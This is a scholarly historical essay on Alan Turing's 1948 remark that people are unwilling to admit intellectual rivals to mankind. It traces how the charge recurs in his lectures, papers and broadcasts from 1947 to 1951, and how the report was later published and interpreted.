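# Turing's 1948 remark that people are unwilling to admit rivals in intellectual power

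## The 1948 report and what the passage says

At the opening of his 1948 report "Intelligent Machinery", Alan Turing gave five reasons for the common assumption that machines cannot be intelligent. The first was people's "unwillingness to admit the possibility that mankind can have any rivals in intellectual power". He wrote the report for the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the British government laboratory that had employed him since 1945, and it was not published in his lifetime.

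Turing (1912–1954) was an English mathematician. In 1936 he described an abstract "universal machine" that could carry out any calculation whose rules someone could write down, and the programmable computer grew out of that idea. During the Second World War he broke the German navy's Enigma cipher. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) then recruited him to design an electronic version of the universal machine, and his design became known as the Automatic Computing Engine, or ACE.

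### A year's leave from the ACE

By 1947 the ACE was going badly. The NPL had handed the engineering to the Post Office's research station, which could spare only two men, and a later in-house electronics group did little better. In April 1948 John Womersley, head of the NPL's Mathematics Division, judged that the hardware had been "probably as far advanced 18 months ago". According to Copeland (2004), in *The Essential Turing*, a thoroughly disheartened Turing applied in mid-1947 for a year's leave at Cambridge.

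Machine intelligence was the stated reason for Turing's sabbatical. The NPL's director, Sir Charles Darwin, a grandson of the naturalist, wrote in a letter that July that the laboratory had so far planned the machine for work comparable to that of the lower parts of the brain. Turing wanted to see how much a machine could do for the higher parts: "could a machine be made that could learn by experience?" Darwin thought this theoretical work "better done away from here" and was willing to pay Turing's full salary. Turing preferred half, saying that full pay would make him feel he ought not to play tennis in the morning.

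In May 1948 Turing took a post at the University of Manchester instead of returning to the NPL, breaking what Darwin called a "gentleman's agreement" to go back for at least two years. The NPL's short history places the report before his departure, but the text gives the memory capacity of the Manchester computer "as actually working" on 8 July 1948, so Copeland dates the writing to that summer. Turing had already left the laboratory by then, though the report was an account of his year's leave from it.

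### The wording of reason (a)

Turing begins the report by asking whether machinery can show intelligent behaviour, and says that "it is usually assumed without argument that it is not possible". He cites stock phrases such as "acting like a machine" as signs of this assumption, then lists five things that might have produced it. This order affects how much the remark about rivals claims. If people hold a view without arguing for it, there may be no argument to answer, and one can only ask where the view came from. Reluctance to admit rivals, religious scruple and long experience of crude machines could each have led people to the view, but none of them proves anything. Turing starts to treat the same five items as objections and reply to them only in his second section, "Refutation of some objections".

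Turing calls the five "some of the reasons", which allows for others. He lists the unwillingness first but does not rank the reasons by strength or by how widespread they are.

Turing's remark is about people who are unwilling to admit that human beings could have rivals in intellectual power. They need not have examined the prospects of computing and found them poor. The possibility they resist is also quite modest, since "any rivals" would include a machine that merely matched human beings, and nothing in this first sentence requires a cleverer one.

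In the next sentence, Turing writes that the unwillingness occurs "as much amongst intellectual people as amongst others", and adds that "they have more to lose". He does not say that intellectual people are more unwilling than others. One might expect scholars and scientists to be better than most at following an argument to an unwelcome conclusion, and the natural reading is that their larger stake cancels this advantage. Turing does not say what they have to lose. It could be their posts, their standing, or the pleasure of being good at something that nothing else on earth can do. He also names no one and cites no evidence, since this is an observation about people he had met or read.

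Turing then says that those who do admit the possibility "all agree that its realization would be very disagreeable". He thus separates disliking the prospect of a mechanical rival from refusing to admit that one could exist, which the charge might seem to run together. The dislike may also partly explain the refusal, since if even those who face the possibility find it unpleasant, it is less surprising that others decline to face it. Taken literally, "all" includes Turing himself, who plainly admitted the possibility, but the sentence is too dry to show whether he shared the feeling.

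Turing ends by comparing machines with animals. "The same situation arises", he says, with the possibility that some other animal species might supersede us, which is "almost as disagreeable" and whose "theoretical possibility is indisputable". To supersede someone is more than to rival them, but Turing does not comment on the change. He also leaves the reader to finish the argument. Nobody who accepts that species change over time can rule out in principle that another species might overtake us, however unpleasant that would be. Unpleasantness therefore does not count against possibility in the animal case, and it should not in the case of machines either.

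Turing's comparison with a rival animal species removes one bad reason for doubting that machines could think, but it gives no reason to believe they could. Evolution has already produced one intelligent species, so a second would require no new principle, whereas in 1948 there was no thinking machine to serve as a precedent. Turing seems to have understood that he needed a separate argument for machines. Several sections later, he says the "great positive reason" is that engineers can imitate any small part of a man. Microphones imitate the ear, television cameras imitate the eye, and electronic circuits seem to have the essential properties of nerves.

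### The other four reasons and Turing's replies

Reason (b) is a religious belief that trying to build such machines is "a sort of Promethean irreverence", after Prometheus, who in Greek myth defied the gods by giving fire to mankind. Strictly, this is a belief about what people ought to attempt. It could be true even if the machines were feasible, and there would be little point in forbidding an impossible project.

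Reason (c) is that the machines people knew until about 1940 did simple and mostly repetitive jobs, so it was natural to suppose that machines could do nothing else. Turing illustrates this attitude with a passage from *The Mind of the Maker* by the novelist and religious writer Dorothy Sayers, in which a machine, by its nature, only repeats one action for as long as it runs. He replies that newer machines such as ENIAC, the American electronic computer completed in 1945, could perform immense numbers of operations without repeating themselves. For the ACE, he put the number at about 10 to the power of 60,000. He says this answers the objection "in its crudest form" and promises to treat subtler versions later in the report.

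Reason (d) comes from mathematics. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic has statements it can neither prove nor disprove, and in 1936 Alonzo Church and Turing extended this limitation to mechanical procedures. Any machine built to decide whether mathematical statements are true, and never to give a wrong answer, will therefore give no answer in some cases. Human mathematicians, by contrast, seem able to keep finding more powerful methods, so according to this objection they must have something that machines lack.

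Turing replies that the theorems constrain a machine that must never make a mistake, and that "this is not a requirement for intelligence". To show why, he retells a story about the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss as a schoolboy. Told to add 15 + 18 + 21 and so on up to 54, Gauss wrote down 483 at once, because he had seen that the numbers rise in equal steps and that a short formula gives their sum. Turing then imagines the teacher setting several such sums, followed by one that ran from 23 to 199 in steps of 11, except that the ninth number was 112 instead of 111. Gauss might have applied his formula without noticing and got a total that was one too small. A duller child, adding the numbers one at a time, would have avoided the error. Gauss's mistake would have come from the same habit of mind that made him brilliant, so a machine that is not allowed to make such mistakes may be unable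 to be clever.

Reason (e) holds that any intelligence a machine shows is only a reflection of its maker's. Turing compares this to crediting a teacher with whatever a pupil later discovers. The teacher may be pleased with the success of his methods, and may have foreseen in broad outline what the pupil would do, but he cannot claim results he never communicated. Turing thought machines already stood in this relation to their designers "in a small degree". His example was a "paper machine" for chess, a set of written rules that a person follows with pencil and paper as exactly as a computer would. He reported that playing against one gave a definite feeling of pitting one's wits against something alive.

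By contrast, Turing calls reasons (a) and (b) "purely emotional" and says that they "do not really need to be refuted". He doubts that any reply would persuade someone who insisted on a refutation, but he thinks that "the actual production of the machines would probably have some effect". This is consistent with how he introduced the two reasons, since people are unlikely to be argued out of a view they did not reach by reasoning, but a working machine might change how they feel.

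Turing still gives the two reasons some weight. He says that in so far as "we" are influenced by them, we are bound to feel rather uneasy about the whole project, at least for the present. He adds that nobody can dismiss them entirely, since he considers our notion of intelligence "emotional rather than mathematical". This seems odd, since if the objections are mere feeling, it is hard to see why they should bear on what machinery can do. Turing explains why some twenty printed pages later, in the report's last section.

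### Intelligence as an emotional concept

Turing opens that section, titled "Intelligence as an emotional concept", by saying that how far we regard something as behaving intelligently depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing's own properties. We are less inclined to call an object intelligent if we can explain and predict what it does, as with a thermostat, or if we see little plan behind it, as with a dripping tap. Two people can therefore disagree about whether the same object is intelligent, even if neither has missed anything in its behaviour, because the one who says no "would have found out the rules" it follows.

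Turing proposes "a little experiment on these lines" with three men. A and C are "rather poor" chess players. B operates a paper machine, a set of rules he works through by hand, which plays "a not very bad game". He should preferably be both a mathematician and a chess player, so that he can work fairly fast. The experiment uses two rooms, with some arrangement for passing moves between them. C plays a game against either A or the paper machine. He has only the moves to go on, and "may find it quite difficult to tell which he is playing".

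Turing does not say how the experiment bears on his claim, but the set-up makes it fairly clear. B and C see the same moves from the machine and differ only in what they know about them. C does not know the rules and may take the moves for a person's choices. B computes each move from the rules in front of him, so he has every reason to see only procedure.

The experiment is weak evidence because Turing gives no number of games, no names and no score. He says in brackets that it is "a rather idealized form of an experiment I have actually done". The University of Auckland's *Alan Turing*, a chronology of his work, dates the first game of Turochamp, a chess program that Turing devised with his friend David Champernowne, to 1948. Turochamp may have been the paper machine he had in mind, though he does not name it in the report.

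Temtsin and Bartneck (2026), in *Turing's First Imitation Game*, ask why the human players should be poor ones. They point out that if Turing had only wanted a game that takes intelligence, a player of any strength would have served as A. According to the research on chess skill they cite, weaker players rely more on searching through possible moves, and stronger players more on recognizing familiar positions. A weak player concentrating on the board is therefore working more like the machine, and they conclude that the game tests how far a human being can approximate a machine as well as the reverse. This fits Turing's remark, elsewhere in the report, that a man who is concentrating approximates a machine without interference. A simpler explanation is that the paper machine was no better than "not very bad", so a strong A would have given himself away by winning easily, and a strong C might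 have spotted the machine's characteristic blunders. Temtsin and Bartneck also treat the outcome as Turing's positive answer to the report's opening question, but "may find it quite difficult" seems to me too weak a phrase to support that reading.

Philosophers have argued over how much the phrase "emotional concept" commits Turing to. Proudfoot (2022), in *An Analysis of Turing’s Criterion for ‘Thinking’*, considers three readings. The first is that Turing is making the general point that every judgment needs a judge, but that is true of most concepts, and Turing writes as if intelligence were special. The second is that he is warning that our state of mind leads us into error, as his phrase "temptation to imagine intelligence" suggests. Proudfoot rejects this reading because Turing's more famous 1950 test depends on an observer taking the machine to be intelligent. She prefers the third,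 that the response of a suitable observer is part of what it is to be intelligent, much as some philosophers hold that being red is partly a matter of looking red to people with normal vision. Her argument relies on the 1950 test, and the 1948 text alone does not settle whether the second or third reading is correct.

On either reading, the puzzle about reason (a) becomes easier. If the verdict "intelligent" depends partly on the state of mind of the person giving it, someone unwilling to admit rivals may withhold it from a machine that someone else would call intelligent. This unwillingness needs no refutation because it is not evidence about the machine, but it can still affect what people are prepared to call intelligent. Turing does not draw this connection explicitly. The observer in his closing section says no because he has worked out the rules, which is different from saying no out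 of pride, but the phrase "our own state of mind" is broad enough to include both.

### What the report proposed, and how the NPL took it

Much of "Intelligent Machinery" is about how machines could be taught, rather than about prejudice or chess. Turing suggests that a human infant's cortex is an "unorganised machine", with largely random connections, that upbringing and teaching gradually organize, and that engineers might do the same with hardware. His simplest example is a randomly wired network of identical two-input units, each in state 0 or 1. Copeland and Proudfoot, in *On Alan Turing's Anticipation of Connectionism*, think he was probably the first to consider building computing machines out of such networks. For training he turned to another design, whose table of behaviour starts out mostly blank. When the machine reaches a blank entry, it chooses at random and records the choice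 as tentative. A "pain" signal from the teacher cancels all tentative entries, and a "pleasure" signal makes them permanent. Turing added an external memory to one of these machines and, working by hand, organized it into a universal machine. He admitted that the method was "perhaps a little disappointing", because it was not much like teaching a child.

Turing also considered taking a man as a whole and replacing each part with machinery, including cameras, loudspeakers and wheels. To learn for itself, the machine would have to roam the countryside, where "the danger to the ordinary citizen would be serious", and it would still have no contact with "food, sex, sport and many other things". Turing rejected this plan as too slow and impracticable, but it was the one people remembered. Michael Woodger, who worked on the ACE at the NPL, recalled jokes there about Turing letting a robot loose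 in the countryside.

Turing was nervous about the report's reception. His friend Donald Michie recalled him saying, in some agitation, "A bit thin for a year's time off!" Darwin was displeased. According to Copeland, he called the report a "schoolboy's essay" and "not suitable for publication". Copeland cites the minutes of the NPL's executive committee for 28 September 1948 and his own 1995 interview with Robin Gandy, the logician to whom Turing left his manuscripts. The citation does not show which words came from the minutes and which from Gandy, speaking 47 years later.

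The evidence does not support counting Darwin among the intellectual people who had more to lose. His recorded criticisms concern the quality of the report and do not address its thesis. A year earlier, he had himself cited the question of a machine that learns by experience as a good reason to give Turing the time off.

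## The same charge in Turing's lectures, articles and broadcasts, 1946 to 1951

Darwin had already taken a public position on thinking machines in November 1946, when he joined a dispute in *The Times* over the phrase "electronic brain". The phrase had reached the newspapers through a speech by Lord Mountbatten, the wartime Allied commander in South-East Asia.

### The "electronic brain" letters of 1946

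Mountbatten spoke to the British Institution of Radio Engineers on 31 October, using material from the NPL that included Turing's forecasts. *An "Electronic Brain"* (1946), in the New Zealand newspaper the *Press*, reported his claims that one of the new machines could play chess and that a desk-sized "memory machine" would replace the reference library. Mountbatten called the change a "revolution of the mind".

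Douglas Hartree, a Cambridge mathematician who had used the ENIAC in America, objected in a letter that *The Times* printed on 7 November under a heading that included the words "No Substitute for Thought". Gonçalves (2024), in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, quotes him as writing that the machines "can only do precisely what they are instructed to do". Darwin supported him a few days later, writing that a very great part of the brain is "an unconscious automatic machine" and that engineers could aspire to imitate only that part. He added that the new machines would "in no way replace thought" and would increase the need for it.

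Both men sounded less firm on the radio. Jones (2016), in *Brains, Tortoises, and Octopuses*, describes a BBC talk of 9 November in which Darwin said that Turing had worked out how far one could imagine a machine "which would imitate the processes of thought". Darwin hoped that the ACE would correspond to "a rather higher level of the brain" than the American machines. He gave the modest example that the ACE could take one course if a result was greater than 7 and another if not. In December Hartree told listeners that this ability gave a machine "a limited amount of judgement". He still rejected the term "electronic brain" because the programmer had to settle every possible course in advance.

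Neither man simply refused to consider the question. Hartree's reason was a fair description of how people then used computers. Turing attacked the weak point in the argument, the step from how computers were used to what they could ever do. The dispute was also political. According to Gonçalves, in *Lady Lovelace's Objection*, one question between Turing and Hartree was whether talk of thinking machines belonged to a fashion for decrying "human reason" that "leads straight to Nazism". That worry is about what believing in thinking machines might do to people, and it could be justified even if the belief were true.

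### Masters and servants, 1947

The earliest known version of Turing's charge is in his *Lecture on the Automatic Computing Engine*, which he gave to the London Mathematical Society on 20 February 1947, three months after the letters. He estimated that the ACE would do the work of about 10,000 "computers", which still meant people who calculated for a living. He divided those who would work with the machine into masters, who would write its instruction tables (now called programs), and servants, who would feed it with cards, assemble data and repair faults.

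Turing expected the machine to take over both roles. Mechanical limbs and sense organs would replace the servants. The masters could be replaced too, because once any technique becomes routine, someone can write a program to carry it out. But the masters would be the ones to write that program, and they might refuse. In that case, Turing said, they would "surround the whole of their work with mystery and make excuses", in "well chosen gibberish", whenever anyone made "dangerous suggestions", presumably that a machine could do the job.

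The masters in this story seem to understand quite well that a machine could replace them, and Turing predicts that they will use gibberish to conceal it. The people in his 1948 report, by contrast, are unwilling to admit the possibility at all, perhaps even to themselves. The 1947 motive is also narrower, since the masters fear for their jobs rather than for the standing of mankind. Turing was describing his own profession to an audience of mathematicians, whom he had just told that the ACE would need a great many of them. He called this kind of reaction "a very real danger", so the danger in 1947 comes from the people who resist the machines.

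Later in the lecture Turing took up Hartree's point, without naming him. He agreed that machines follow their instructions, and that people had so far used them only for jobs "thought out in detail". But he argued that a program could be allowed to alter its own instructions, and might eventually get results by methods nobody had foreseen. He compared it to a pupil who had "added much more by his own work" to what his master taught him, and used the comparison again in the 1948 report.

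He also accused people of judging machines by a double standard. He said that when a mathematician blunders while trying a new method, we overlook it and give him another chance, whereas the machine "would probably be allowed no mercy". Turing asked for "fair play" for machines. This complaint is easier to test than the one about gibberish, because we can compare how people judge the same mistake by a mathematician and a machine without guessing at their motives.

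### Jefferson and the sonnet, 1949

Turing's most prominent opponent was Geoffrey Jefferson, professor of neurosurgery at Manchester, who gave a lecture called "The Mind of Mechanical Man" in London on 9 June 1949. In its best-remembered passage, Jefferson refused to agree that "machine equals brain" until a machine could write a sonnet or compose a concerto "because of thoughts and emotions felt", and know that it had done so.

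Gonçalves shows that Jefferson's case was broader than that. Jefferson argued that sex hormones produce peculiarities of behaviour that a machine without them could not share. The neurophysiologist Grey Walter had proposed mechanical tortoises that responded to their surroundings, and Jefferson imagined one that shunned bright light, cold and loud noises so convincingly that a credulous onlooker would take it for real. He thought another tortoise would soon find it "a puzzling companion and a disappointing mate". He held that speech separates human beings from the highest animals, and cited Descartes's remark that a parrot repeats words without using them to express its own thoughts. He also pointed out that a nerve impulse is partly chemical and depends on continuous quantities, while a digital computer moves between separate states.

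These are claims about what brains have and machines lack, and their truth does not depend on how Jefferson felt about rivals. He also said that the idea of thinking like machines suited "certain political dogmas inimical to man's happiness" and wore away the religious faith on which good conduct had rested. Turing could have cited him as someone troubled by the consequences, but Jefferson had also offered several arguments on the facts.

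*The Times* reported the lecture under the headline "No Mind for Mechanical Man" and asked Turing for a comment, which it printed on 11 June. He saw no reason why a machine should not enter any field of the human intellect and "eventually compete on equal terms". He did not exclude even sonnets, though he thought the comparison not quite fair because a machine's sonnet "will be better appreciated by another machine".

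Three days later the paper printed a letter from Illtyd Trethowan, a Benedictine monk, who urged "responsible scientists" to "be quick to dissociate themselves" from Turing's programme. Trethowan mentioned the people of *Erewhon*, Samuel Butler's satirical novel of 1872, who guard themselves against the possible hostility of machines. On 25 June the *British Medical Journal* published Jefferson's lecture with an editorial that also mentioned Butler's novel. The editorial commented that Turing probably "did not mean this to be taken too seriously" when he made the sonnet remark. In the same issue Max Newman, the Manchester mathematician who had recruited Turing, tried to calm the dispute. He wrote that the first question was whether machines could imitate anything that deserved the name of thought, and if so how much.

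Turing and Jefferson argued at a discussion in Manchester on 27 October 1949, recorded in a rough set of notes titled *The Mind and the Computing Machine*. Jefferson admitted that the respiratory system is mechanical, "but not 'Mind'". When Turing described a machine that, on reaching a contradiction, would go back over the steps that had led to it, Jefferson asked whether human beings did this kind of thing. Turing answered that mathematicians did, and someone murmured, "are mathematicians human beings?" The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi maintained that nobody can fully specify a mind the way one can specify a machine. Turing replied that people called the mind unspecifiable only because no one had specified it yet.

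In these notes, Turing never accuses anyone of being unwilling to admit rivals. The notes are brief and may leave things out, but with his critics in the room, he seems to have responded to what they said without questioning their motives.

### The heads-in-the-sand objection, 1950

Turing read Jefferson's printed lecture around the end of 1949 and marked it in pencil. In October 1950 the philosophical journal *Mind* published his paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, which was partly a reply to the lecture. In it Turing proposed the test now named after him, in which a questioner exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. He then answered nine objections, the second of which is a new form of reason (a).

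He called this the "heads in the sand" objection. Its holders feel that the results "would be too dreadful" if machines could think, so they hope and believe that machines cannot. In 1948 he had listed the unwillingness as a cause of people's opinion and had mentioned separately that the prospect was disagreeable. Now he combined the two into one argument, from "it would be dreadful" to "it cannot happen". The argument is plainly bad when written out, and Turing admitted that people seldom express it "quite so openly", but he thought it "affects most of us who think about it at all". The "us" makes this gentler than the 1947 version and appears to include Turing.

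He also said that we like to believe man is superior to the rest of creation, and that it is best if he is "*necessarily* superior", because then he cannot lose "his commanding position". The word "necessarily" helps to explain why people look for a proof that machines can never think, even though the poor performance of existing machines might seem enough. Later machines may do better, so only a proof of impossibility would bring lasting security. Turing believed that the same feeling made the theological objection popular. According to that objection, thinking belongs to an immortal soul, which God has given only to human beings. In 1948 he had listed the religious reason separately from the unwillingness to admit rivals.

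Turing now expected the feeling to be "quite strong in intellectual people", because they value the power of thinking more highly than others do and are more inclined to base their belief in human superiority on it. His 1948 report had said only that they had more to lose. In the 1950 explanation, they stand to lose self-esteem, and Turing does not mention employment. The explanation is plausible, but he offered no more evidence for it than for the earlier remark.

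He answered that the argument was not substantial enough to need refuting. "Consolation would be more appropriate", he wrote, and suggested looking for it in "the transmigration of souls", the doctrine that a soul passes into another body after death. The joke probably depends on the previous page, where he had told religious readers that builders of thinking machines would merely be providing "mansions for the souls" that God creates. A person afraid of being outdone by machines might then look forward to coming back as one. But offering consolation implies that something bad has happened or may happen, so Turing was rejecting the inference without denying that the consequences could be dreadful.

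Turing did not use this reply against everyone. He answered Jefferson's demand for felt emotion with an argument, under the heading "The Argument from Consciousness". If the only way to know that a machine thinks is to be that machine, the only way to know that another man thinks is to be that man, and nobody follows that rule in practice. He also imagined questioning a machine about a sonnet it had written, and doubted that Jefferson would dismiss good, sustained answers as an "easy contrivance". Turing expected most supporters of this argument to give it up when pressed, but he thought those who held the theological or heads-in-the-sand objection would "probably not be interested in any criteria".

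Pride comes up again under the mathematical objection, which rests on Gödel's theorem and related results. Turing wrote that when we ask a machine a question that it must get wrong, we have "a certain feeling of superiority". He also answered the objection. He accepted that the feeling was genuine but thought it unimportant, since we often give wrong answers ourselves and our "petty triumph" is over only one machine.

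### The broadcast of May 1951

Turing took the subject to a wider audience in "Can Digital Computers Think?", a talk broadcast on the BBC's Third Programme on 15 May 1951 and repeated on 3 July. Talks on this highbrow station typically reached about 90,000 people. Turing's was the third in a series by five computer pioneers (Jones, 2004, *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*). Hartree had opened the series ten days earlier by warning listeners not to "jump to the conclusion" that a machine was thinking for itself.

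In most of the talk, Turing argued that a suitable program could make a digital computer behave like a brain. He said that critics could "quite reasonably" challenge several of his assumptions, including the assumption that one can in principle predict a brain's behaviour by calculation. He also fully agreed with anyone who objected to the term "electronic brain" because nobody yet knew how to write the program. He then turned to what he called the irrational arguments. He said that many people were extremely opposed to the idea of a thinking machine, and he believed this was not for any rational reason but "simply because they do not like the idea".

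This is the bluntest form of the charge, and in the same talk Turing took the dislike more seriously than he had before. A thinking machine, he said, might turn out to be cleverer than its makers, "and then where should we be?" He thought that human beings would "feel greatly humbled" as a species "even if we could" stay in charge of such machines, for instance by switching them off at well-chosen times. His wording leaves open the possibility that we could not, but he did not pursue it, because his point was that we would feel humbled even if the switch worked.

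Turing also returned to the comparison with animals, replacing the unnamed species of 1948 with "the pig or the rat". We have lived with pigs and rats for so long without their growing much cleverer, he explained, that we don't worry about them and assume they will not overtake us for several million years. If the danger from machines comes at all, however, it will almost certainly be "within the next millennium", which is "remote but not astronomically remote" and can reasonably give us anxiety. Turing had used the animals in 1948 to show that an unpleasant thing can be possible, and in 1951 he also used them to show that a possible thing can be too distant to trouble anyone, and why that excuse is weaker for machines.

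The thousand years is an outer limit for machines surpassing us, so it is consistent with Turing's prediction, in the same talk, that by the end of the century it would be extremely hard to tell a machine's typed answers from a man's. That prediction was only about imitating a person in conversation.

Turing observed that speakers on this subject usually offer "a grain of comfort" by naming some human characteristic that they say no machine could ever imitate. He declined to do so because he believed "that no such bounds can be set". He hoped, however, that nobody would put great effort into copying the human body, and he expected the results of such attempts to have the unpleasant quality of artificial flowers.

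### *A Heretical Theory* and *Erewhon*

Turing's other text of about 1951, "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory", begins much as the 1948 report does, with a commonplace that people accept "without question", in this case "You cannot make a machine to think for you". Most of the talk is about how a schoolmaster might educate a machine. In the last paragraph he assumes, "for the sake of argument", that such machines are possible, and considers the consequences of building them.

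He expected great opposition, unless religious toleration had advanced a good deal since the days of Galileo. Intellectuals "afraid of being put out of a job" would resist as well. Turing had described the job motive in 1947, but here he attributed it to intellectuals in general and thought they were probably mistaken. They would have plenty to do trying to understand what the machines were saying and keeping their own intelligence up to the machines' standard.

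Turing's reassurance is brief. He thought that once machine thinking had started, it would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", since the machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. "At some stage therefore", we should have to expect them "to take control", in the way that Butler describes in *Erewhon*. Turing gives reasons for expecting machines to become cleverer than people, but he refers to the novel instead of explaining how or why cleverer machines would take charge.

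Butler's country of Erewhon has destroyed its advanced machinery, after one of its writers argued that machines were evolving and would eventually dominate mankind. After Turing's death, his mother recalled that he was particularly fond of the book in his late teens, and guessed that it had "possibly" set him thinking about building an intelligent machine. The bibliography of his 1950 paper is firmer evidence, since it lists the three chapters that contain the argument about machines, though it misdates the novel to 1865. The 1948 passage may also owe something to Butler, since it sets machines beside a rival species, but Turing does not mention him there and anyone familiar with evolution could have made the comparison. By 1951 Turing was using an image that his critics had used against him two years earlier.

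Accounts differ on whether *A Heretical Theory* was broadcast. It was not part of the Third Programme series. Copeland says that Turing gave it on *The '51 Society*, a discussion programme that the BBC Home Service made in Manchester. His source for the programme is a June 2001 interview with the mathematician Peter Hilton, a regular member of its panel. Gonçalves describes it as a lecture to the "51 Society" at Manchester, and The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook, in *The Turing Test, 1950*, calls it "another 1951 lecture", separate from the broadcasts. None of them gives a date of transmission. If the society was the radio programme, the first two descriptions could refer to the same event, and the printed text acknowledges the BBC's permission. A broadcast is therefore likely but unproved, so it is safer to call it a "talk".

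### How the charge changed

| Text | Who is unwilling | What they stand to lose | How Turing answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 lecture | The "masters" who program the machine | Their jobs | Warns against their excuses and asks for "fair play" for machines |
| 1948 report | People in general, intellectual people included | Unspecified, but intellectual people have "more to lose" | Says no refutation is needed and that working machines might have some effect |
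| 1950 paper | "Most of us", and probably intellectual people especially | Belief in human superiority, and man's "commanding position" | Offers consolation instead of refutation |
| 1951 broadcast | "Many people" | Their pride as a species, and possibly their hold over the machines | Calls the opposition irrational, but accepts that the prospect can cause anxiety |
| *A Heretical Theory*, about 1951 | Religious opponents and intellectuals | For the intellectuals, their jobs | Says they are probably wrong about the jobs, then expects machines to take control |

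Turing first raises loss of control in this series in 1951. The 1948 passage is about rivals in intellectual power, and its remark about being superseded concerns another animal species. It does not describe a machine taking charge or anyone trying to switch one off. The phrase "commanding position" in 1950 comes closer, but it could refer to man's rank above other creatures as easily as to his power over them, and Turing does not say there that machines would command anyone. His use of the word "danger" shifts in the same direction. In 1947 he applied it to programmers who might obstruct the machines, and in 1951 he applied it to the machines.

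## Publication, interpretation and use in debates about AI risk, 1968 to 2026

Of the five texts in which Turing made the charge, only the 1950 paper was in print when he died in 1954. The others came out in an order that had little to do with when he wrote them. According to *Turing Sources*, a bibliography by Turing's biographer Hodges, *A Heretical Theory* appeared in a 1959 memoir by Turing's mother, the 1948 report in 1968 and the 1947 lecture in 1986. The earliest printing he lists for the 1951 broadcast is from 1999. The prediction in *A Heretical Theory* that machines would take control was therefore in print nine years before the 1948 remark about rivals.

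### How the report reached print

"Intelligent Machinery" first appeared in 1968, in a collection of papers on cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Copeland notes that the editors, C. R. Evans and A. D. J. Robertson, worked in the NPL's Autonomics Division. The report had greatly displeased the NPL's director twenty years before. Hodges gives the book's title as *Cybernetics: Key Papers* and its publisher as University Park Press, while Copeland gives *Key Papers: Cybernetics* and Butterworths of London. They agree on the editors and the year, so these are presumably two issues of the same book.

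The other candidate for first publication is *Machine Intelligence 5*, which Bernard Meltzer and Turing's friend Donald Michie edited for Edinburgh University Press. King's College, Cambridge, holds an offprint from it among Turing's papers, and the catalogue entry, AMT/B/28, dates the offprint to December 1969. The cybernetics collection therefore appeared at least eleven months earlier. Some reference works leave out that collection, which may be why people take the later edition for the first. For example, a bibliography of genetic programming lists only the 1969 and 1992 printings in its entry for *Intelligent machinery*.

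The 1992 printing was in *Mechanical Intelligence*, the volume of Turing's *Collected Works* that Darrel Ince edited. The volume also included the ACE design, the 1947 lecture and the 1950 paper, but neither of the 1951 talks. The printing reproduced the 1969 typesetting, and Hodges regrets that it left some copying errors uncorrected.

One of the 1969 errors reverses Turing's meaning. After writing that a digital computer could do any job of a certain kind, Turing explained that he did not mean engineers could design a computer for each job, but that a single machine, such as the ACE, could do them all with suitable programs. The 1969 text omits the middle of his explanatory sentence, so he appears to deny that one machine could do them all.

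For *The Essential Turing*, Copeland went back to the NPL's document. He used Turing's draft typescript to restore symbols missing from it, and he kept Turing's layout and numbered headings, which the two 1960s editions had not followed. He singles out five mistakes in the 1969 text, none of them in the passage about rivals, but says it also departs from Turing's wording in numerous other places.

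The book, published in 2004, was also the first to collect the five papers that Turing devoted entirely to AI. It included the 1947 lecture too, so readers could compare all the versions of the charge in one volume. Copeland called the report, which had been dismissed in 1948 as a "schoolboy's essay", "the first manifesto of AI".

### The false date of 1947

Meltzer and Michie stated in their introduction that Turing wrote the report in September 1947. The text they printed seemed to confirm this, because it described the Manchester computer as working on 8 August 1947. Copeland says the statement has caused some confusion in the literature.

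The Manchester computer did not yet work in August 1947. It first ran on 21 June 1948, according to both Copeland and the University of Auckland. Turing's own date was seventeen days later, 8 July 1948, which Copeland found written as "8/7/48" in both the finished report and the draft typescript. Whoever prepared the 1969 text had changed both the month and the year. The new year fits the editors' dating, but the wrong month suggests carelessness as much as a deliberate correction.

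The editors' mistaken date of September 1947 may have come from the report itself. In a passage on how the ACE identified positions in its memory, Turing wrote "(Sept 1947)" beside a detail of the design. He probably left the NPL for Cambridge at the end of that month, so he may have been describing the machine as he last knew it. Copeland does not suggest this explanation for the mistake, though it is an obvious one.

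The mistaken date of September 1947 affects how one reads the report, because Turing's leave began that month. If he had written the report then, it would be a plan of work instead of an account of his year away, and it would follow the lecture about masters and servants by seven months instead of about seventeen.

### Comic strip, mockery or satire

Historians disagree about how seriously Turing meant his remarks on the future of machines. They have argued mainly over the 1951 texts, which have more jokes and more alarming predictions than the 1948 report.

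Copeland, introducing *A Heretical Theory*, describes its picture of computers taking control as "now hackneyed" and comments, "No doubt this is comic-strip stuff." Bernardo Gonçalves thinks this invites readers to treat Turing's predictions as childish comedy, but Copeland may not have meant that much. The word "now" suggests that he was judging how the picture looked in 2004, and it could have become a cliché long after Turing presented it in earnest. Copeland's comment is therefore better evidence of the low standing of such predictions in 2004 than of Turing's tone in 1951.

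In *Mocking AI Panic*, an article in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, Proudfoot (2015) argues that Turing was making fun of frightened people. She describes newspapers of the 1940s warning that "the controlled monster" could become "the monster in control", and compares them with later warnings by Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. She calls Turing's response to such panic "gentle mockery", though with "a serious edge". Her evidence includes his dry comparison with the pig and the rat, his remark about turning off the power, and his approving mention of *Erewhon*, which she reads as ridicule of people who opposed machines. She adds that he "seemed almost to welcome" the humiliation of the human race.

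Turing ended his humorous comparison with pigs and rats by saying that the danger from machines can reasonably give us anxiety, which suggests he did not think that anxiety was silly. Proudfoot also makes his remark about the power switch more cheerful than it was. In her account, Turing joked that we might be able to keep the machines subservient by turning off the power. He said that we should feel humbled "even if we could".

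Even if Turing was mocking panic in 1951, that reading does not fit his 1948 remark. Someone who panics about thinking machines already believes they are possible, but reason (a) is about people who are unwilling to admit that.

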